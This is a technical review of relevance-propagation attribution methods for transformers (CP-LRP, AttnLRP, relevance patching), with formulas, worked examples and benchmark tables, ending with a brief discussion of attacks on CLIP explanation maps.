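CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants, so it assigns relevance to each entry of the value vectors separately and none to the queries and keys. It also treats the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant. A programmer can implement both rules by blocking gradients through the attention weights and the standard deviation, then computing gradient×input.

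Ali and colleagues tested the rules on nine datasets of texts, molecules and digits. For texts, they started with a sentence of placeholder tokens, restored the original tokens in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, gradient×input scored 0.847 and CP-LRP 0.908, where higher is better. The normalisation rule alone scored 0.907 and the attention rule alone 0.855. On IMDB, another set of film reviews, the attention rule alone did slightly worse than gradient×input. Most of CP-LRP's advantage in these tests therefore came from its normalisation rule.

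### AttnLRP

CP-LRP can't show why a token received attention, because the queries and keys get no relevance. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore split relevance equally between the attention weights and the values. They justify the equal split by the Shapley value: setting either factor of a product to zero makes the product zero, so neither factor deserves more credit than the other. Combined with the ε-rule for the sum over tokens, this gives

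R(Aᵢ) = Σₚ Aᵢvᵢₚ / (2oₚ) · R(oₚ)

where oₚ is entry p of the output and vᵢₚ is the same entry of token i's value. The formula leaves out the small constant in the denominator. Each value entry vᵢₚ receives the corresponding term of the sum.

Relevance then passes from the attention weights to the match scores:

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σₖ R(Aₖ))

Finally, each match score splits its relevance equally between the query and the key.

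Suppose, for simplicity, that every query, key and value is a single number. Two tokens have the values 4 and 8, and their match scores are 1.10 and 0, where the second score is 0 because that token's key is 0. The attention weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5.

| Method | First value | Second value | Query | First key | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 3 | 2 | −0.82 | −0.82 | 3.35 |
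| CP-LRP | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 1 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 2.09 |

The query and the first key have negative relevance under AttnLRP because they direct attention to the token with the smaller value, which lowers the output. CP-LRP does not capture this effect. However, AttnLRP accounts for only 2.09 of the score of 5.

Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss. The softmax gives positive weights even when all match scores are zero, so they treat part of its output as a bias that absorbs relevance. If the rule were forced to conserve relevance, it could assign some to a match score of zero, such as the second one in the example. The next step of the backward pass would then divide by that zero, making the relevance extremely large. They saw such instabilities in preliminary experiments with earlier versions of LRP for transformers.

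For normalisation, AttnLRP keeps the approach of CP-LRP, which Achtibat and colleagues derive from deep Taylor decomposition with a reference point of zero.

Arras and colleagues prove that AttnLRP is also gradient×input with a few changes. Its softmax rule is the ordinary gradient×input rule, and its product rule halves the gradient. So neither AttnLRP nor CP-LRP includes the gradual fade that makes γ-rule maps steadier, unless the user adds the γ-rule in the linear layers.

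### Noise in vision transformers

Achtibat and colleagues applied the γ-rule only in the linear layers of image transformers, because the ε-rule produced visibly noisy maps for these models but not for language models.

To test faithfulness, they removed tokens in both orders and measured the area between the two output curves, where a larger area is better. The table covers the image classifier ViT-B/16 and the language model Llama 2-7B. Llama 2-7B either classified IMDB film reviews or predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles.

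| Method | ViT-B/16 | Llama 2, IMDB | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 (γ-rule) | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On ViT-B/16, switching CP-LRP from the ε-rule to the γ-rule adds 3.53 points, and switching from CP-LRP to AttnLRP adds only another 0.13. The treatment of attention matters much more on Llama 2, where AttnLRP outperforms CP-LRP by about 40%.

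SmoothGrad did not help on ViT-B/16, even after Achtibat and colleagues tuned its noise level. In *Playing the network backward*, AttnLRP was also more stable than SmoothGrad and the gradient on this network. But the γ-rule does not guarantee stable maps on every image transformer. On SwinV2-Tiny, Binder and colleagues found that averages of ordinary γ-rule maps varied more than averages of gradient maps. Achtibat and colleagues also say γ needs careful adjustment.

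### Tests with a known answer

Removal tests create unnatural inputs, so some researchers prefer tasks where they know which tokens should matter. Arras and colleagues used about 29,000 sentences in which a language model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. They explained the difference between the two forms' logits and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scored tokens. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, a good map should highlight "keys". The table shows how often each method succeeded on sentences where the model chose the correct form. The gradient map scores each token by the size of its gradient, ignoring the sign.

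| Model | Gradient map | Gradient×input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 78% | 29% | 69% | 78% | 8% |
| BERT-large | 56% | 21% | 56% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-2 Small | 59% | 26% | 74% | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-2 XL | 58% | 32% | 82% | 78% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28% | 37% | 69% | 88% | 24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 38% | 75% | 89% | 24% |

Both LRP variants far outperform gradient×input on every model. The gradient map is a stronger baseline and matches AttnLRP on BERT-base, but it does little better than chance on the two Llama models. The better LRP variant is CP-LRP on GPT-2 and AttnLRP on BERT and Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain these differences between model families. The test also assumes that the model relied on the subject, but a model can sometimes get the verb right from other words.

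Achtibat and colleagues ran a similar test on question answering, checking whether the most relevant token was part of the answer in the text. On Flan-T5-XL, AttnLRP succeeded in 94% of cases, CP-LRP in 91% and gradient×input in 60%. On Mixtral 8x7B, AttnLRP reached 96%, but CP-LRP fell to 50%, below gradient×input at 56%. Mixtral uses a softmax to choose which of several groups of neurons process each token, and it also multiplies signals within those groups. CP-LRP may do so much worse on Mixtral because it treats the model's many input-dependent weights as constants.

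### Explaining the errors of language models

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied attribution to mistakes that small Qwen3 language models made on common benchmarks. They identified the first wrong token in an answer and a better alternative, then explained the difference between the two logits. In one example, the user asked for a travel plan for Japan in Shakespearean style without commas, but the model used a comma. The gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". AttnLRP and CP-LRP gave more relevance to "not allowed" and "commas".

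Tan and colleagues compared the methods on 60 errors by masking the highest-scored input tokens until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first.

On average, this took 3.7 tokens with the gradient, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 1.7 with AttnLRP. Both LRP variants succeeded on all 60 errors, and the gradient on 58.

Tan and colleagues call this fixing the error, but the test only requires the model to prefer a different token, which may also be wrong. Masking the word "commas" might stop the model from writing a comma at that point, but it also deletes the instruction the model was supposed to follow. The test measures whether a method finds tokens that influence the choice, and it doesn't include a random ordering as a baseline.

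The comparison may also have disadvantaged the gradient, because the baseline appears to use only the gradient's size. Size doesn't distinguish tokens that favoured the error from tokens that opposed it, and masking a token that opposed the error makes the error more likely.

The 60 errors were also unusually clear-cut. Tan and colleagues kept only errors where replacing a single token corrected the answer and the logits differed by more than 1. Depending on the benchmark, 17% to 41% of failures met these criteria.

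They also checked whether AttnLRP's explanation depended on the choice of alternative token. Across 12 errors, an average of 7.5 of the ten tokens with the most positive relevance stayed in the top ten when the alternative changed. This stability is limited but useful, since there is often more than one reasonable alternative.

### Relevance patching

Researchers who study how a language model works often want to know which internal components caused an output. Activation patching answers this by experiment. It runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's activation with the activation from a second prompt, and measures how the output changes. Because this takes a separate run for each component, researchers often use a faster estimate called attribution patching:

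effect ≈ (a₂ − a₁) · ∂L/∂a

Here a₁ and a₂ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and L is the output measure, such as a difference between two logits. The estimate needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. But a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and patching can change an activation a lot.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ from LRP, defined by R = a·ρ. The estimate becomes (a₂ − a₁) · ρ and takes the same number of passes as with the gradient.

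They tested this method, relevance patching, on 100 pairs of prompts such as "After Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The second prompt in each pair swapped the roles of the two names. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each estimate and the result of activation patching for five of the eight models. Each cell lists the figure for the gradient first, then the one for relevance patching. The residual stream is the running sum that the residual connections carry through the network, and the MLPs are the layers of ordinary neurons between the attention layers.

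| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.006 / 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Relevance patching had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where the gradient method had a slightly higher correlation. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model, relevance patching's correlation was only 0.55 to 0.62, so it may be less reliable on larger models.

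Rezaei Jafari and colleagues achieved this improvement without special rules for attention, and they used LRP-0 in the linear layers. Their method differs from the gradient only in how it treats normalisation, activation functions and, in Qwen2 and Gemma2, gates, where the network multiplies two signals. This agrees with the results of Ali and colleagues, in which the normalisation rule mattered most.

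In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues searched Pythia-70M for the small set of internal features that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sets they found with relevance patching reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found with Integrated Gradients, which needed ten integration steps. Both experiments used simple sentence templates and measured a single predicted token, so they do not show how well relevance patching works on longer answers.

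### Two orders of the same product

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* shows that AttnLRP's product rule violates implementation invariance. In the paper's example, a network computes x₁x₂x₃ at the input (2, 3, 4) and outputs 24. The relevance that the rule assigns to each input depends on whether the network multiplies the first two numbers first or the last two first.

| Order | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
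|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The rule splits the relevance equally between the two factors at each multiplication, so the number multiplied last gets the most. Gradient×input violates conservation, but it gives each number 24 regardless of the order.

To test the effect on real data, the paper compared two small networks for MNIST digits with the same weights. Both used linear attention, which omits the softmax and so allows queries, keys and values to be multiplied in either order. The networks computed the same function, but their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79, while their Integrated Gradients maps were identical.

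In standard attention, the softmax comes between the two products, so a programmer cannot reorder them this way. The experiment therefore does not show that AttnLRP maps of ordinary transformers depend on such choices. A possible remedy is for software to treat x₁x₂x₃ as one operation. Achtibat and colleagues state their rule for any number of factors, and it would then give each factor a relevance of 8. The paper on linear attention similarly suggests combining larger parts of the attention layer before applying LRP.

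### Leaving out one token at a time

The same paper compares LRP with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one token is missing. These scores depend only on the function the network computes, but they require a separate run for each token. The experiments used BERT on film reviews from SST and IMDB. In the table, separation is the difference between two removal tests, one starting with the least relevant tokens and one with the most relevant. Higher values are better in every column.

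| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, separation | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does on SST, but practically equally well on IMDB. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* attributes the gap on SST mainly to AttnLRP's softmax rule. The rule relies on the softmax's local slope, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a token entirely. Switching off relevance through the softmax in selected layers improved agreement most in the middle and later layers.

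Leave-one-out is a questionable standard for the whole map, however. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", removing either word may hardly change the prediction, so both get low scores although together they decide it. This may be why the leave-one-out ranking does worse than both LRP variants in the removal tests, by a large margin on the longer IMDB reviews. CP-LRP is therefore the better choice for predicting the effect of removing one word from a short text, but the results do not show that it is more faithful overall. The study did not include the plain gradient or gradient×input, so it does not measure LRP's advantage over them.

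### Attacks on models that combine images and text

Deliberate attacks have also been made on transformers that process images and text. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* attacks CLIP, which represents images and texts as vectors and classifies an image by finding the text with the most similar vector. The attack targets a map of how similar each image patch is to a given text, which is neither an LRP map nor a gradient map.

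The X-Shift attack follows the same plan as earlier manipulations. It changes a limited number of pixels to make selected patches more similar to a target text, such as "ground", while a second term keeps the predicted class, such as "bench". The paper describes it as requiring only partial access to the model, but it needs gradients with respect to the image, so an attacker who can only submit images could not run it as described.

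On three versions of CLIP, the attack changed no class probability by more than 0.004 on average. The highest-scored patches before and after the attack were 62% to 71% the same on ImageNet and 84% to 93% the same on Flickr30k, another set of photographs. The attack therefore changed the maps only partly.

The paper also claims that the term aimed at the explanation drives the change, but its figures do not support this, because the map changed most when the attack omitted that term. This may be because that version still included another term that pulls patches towards the target text.

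None of these transformer studies reports an attack on AttnLRP or CP-LRP maps, so they provide no evidence that either method resists one. Such an attack may be easier to set up on image transformers, because many use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, which lets an attacker compute the second derivatives without first replacing the activation functions. In a language model, an attacker usually has to replace whole tokens and can't make the tiny adjustments that work on pixels, so the attack requires a different kind of search.
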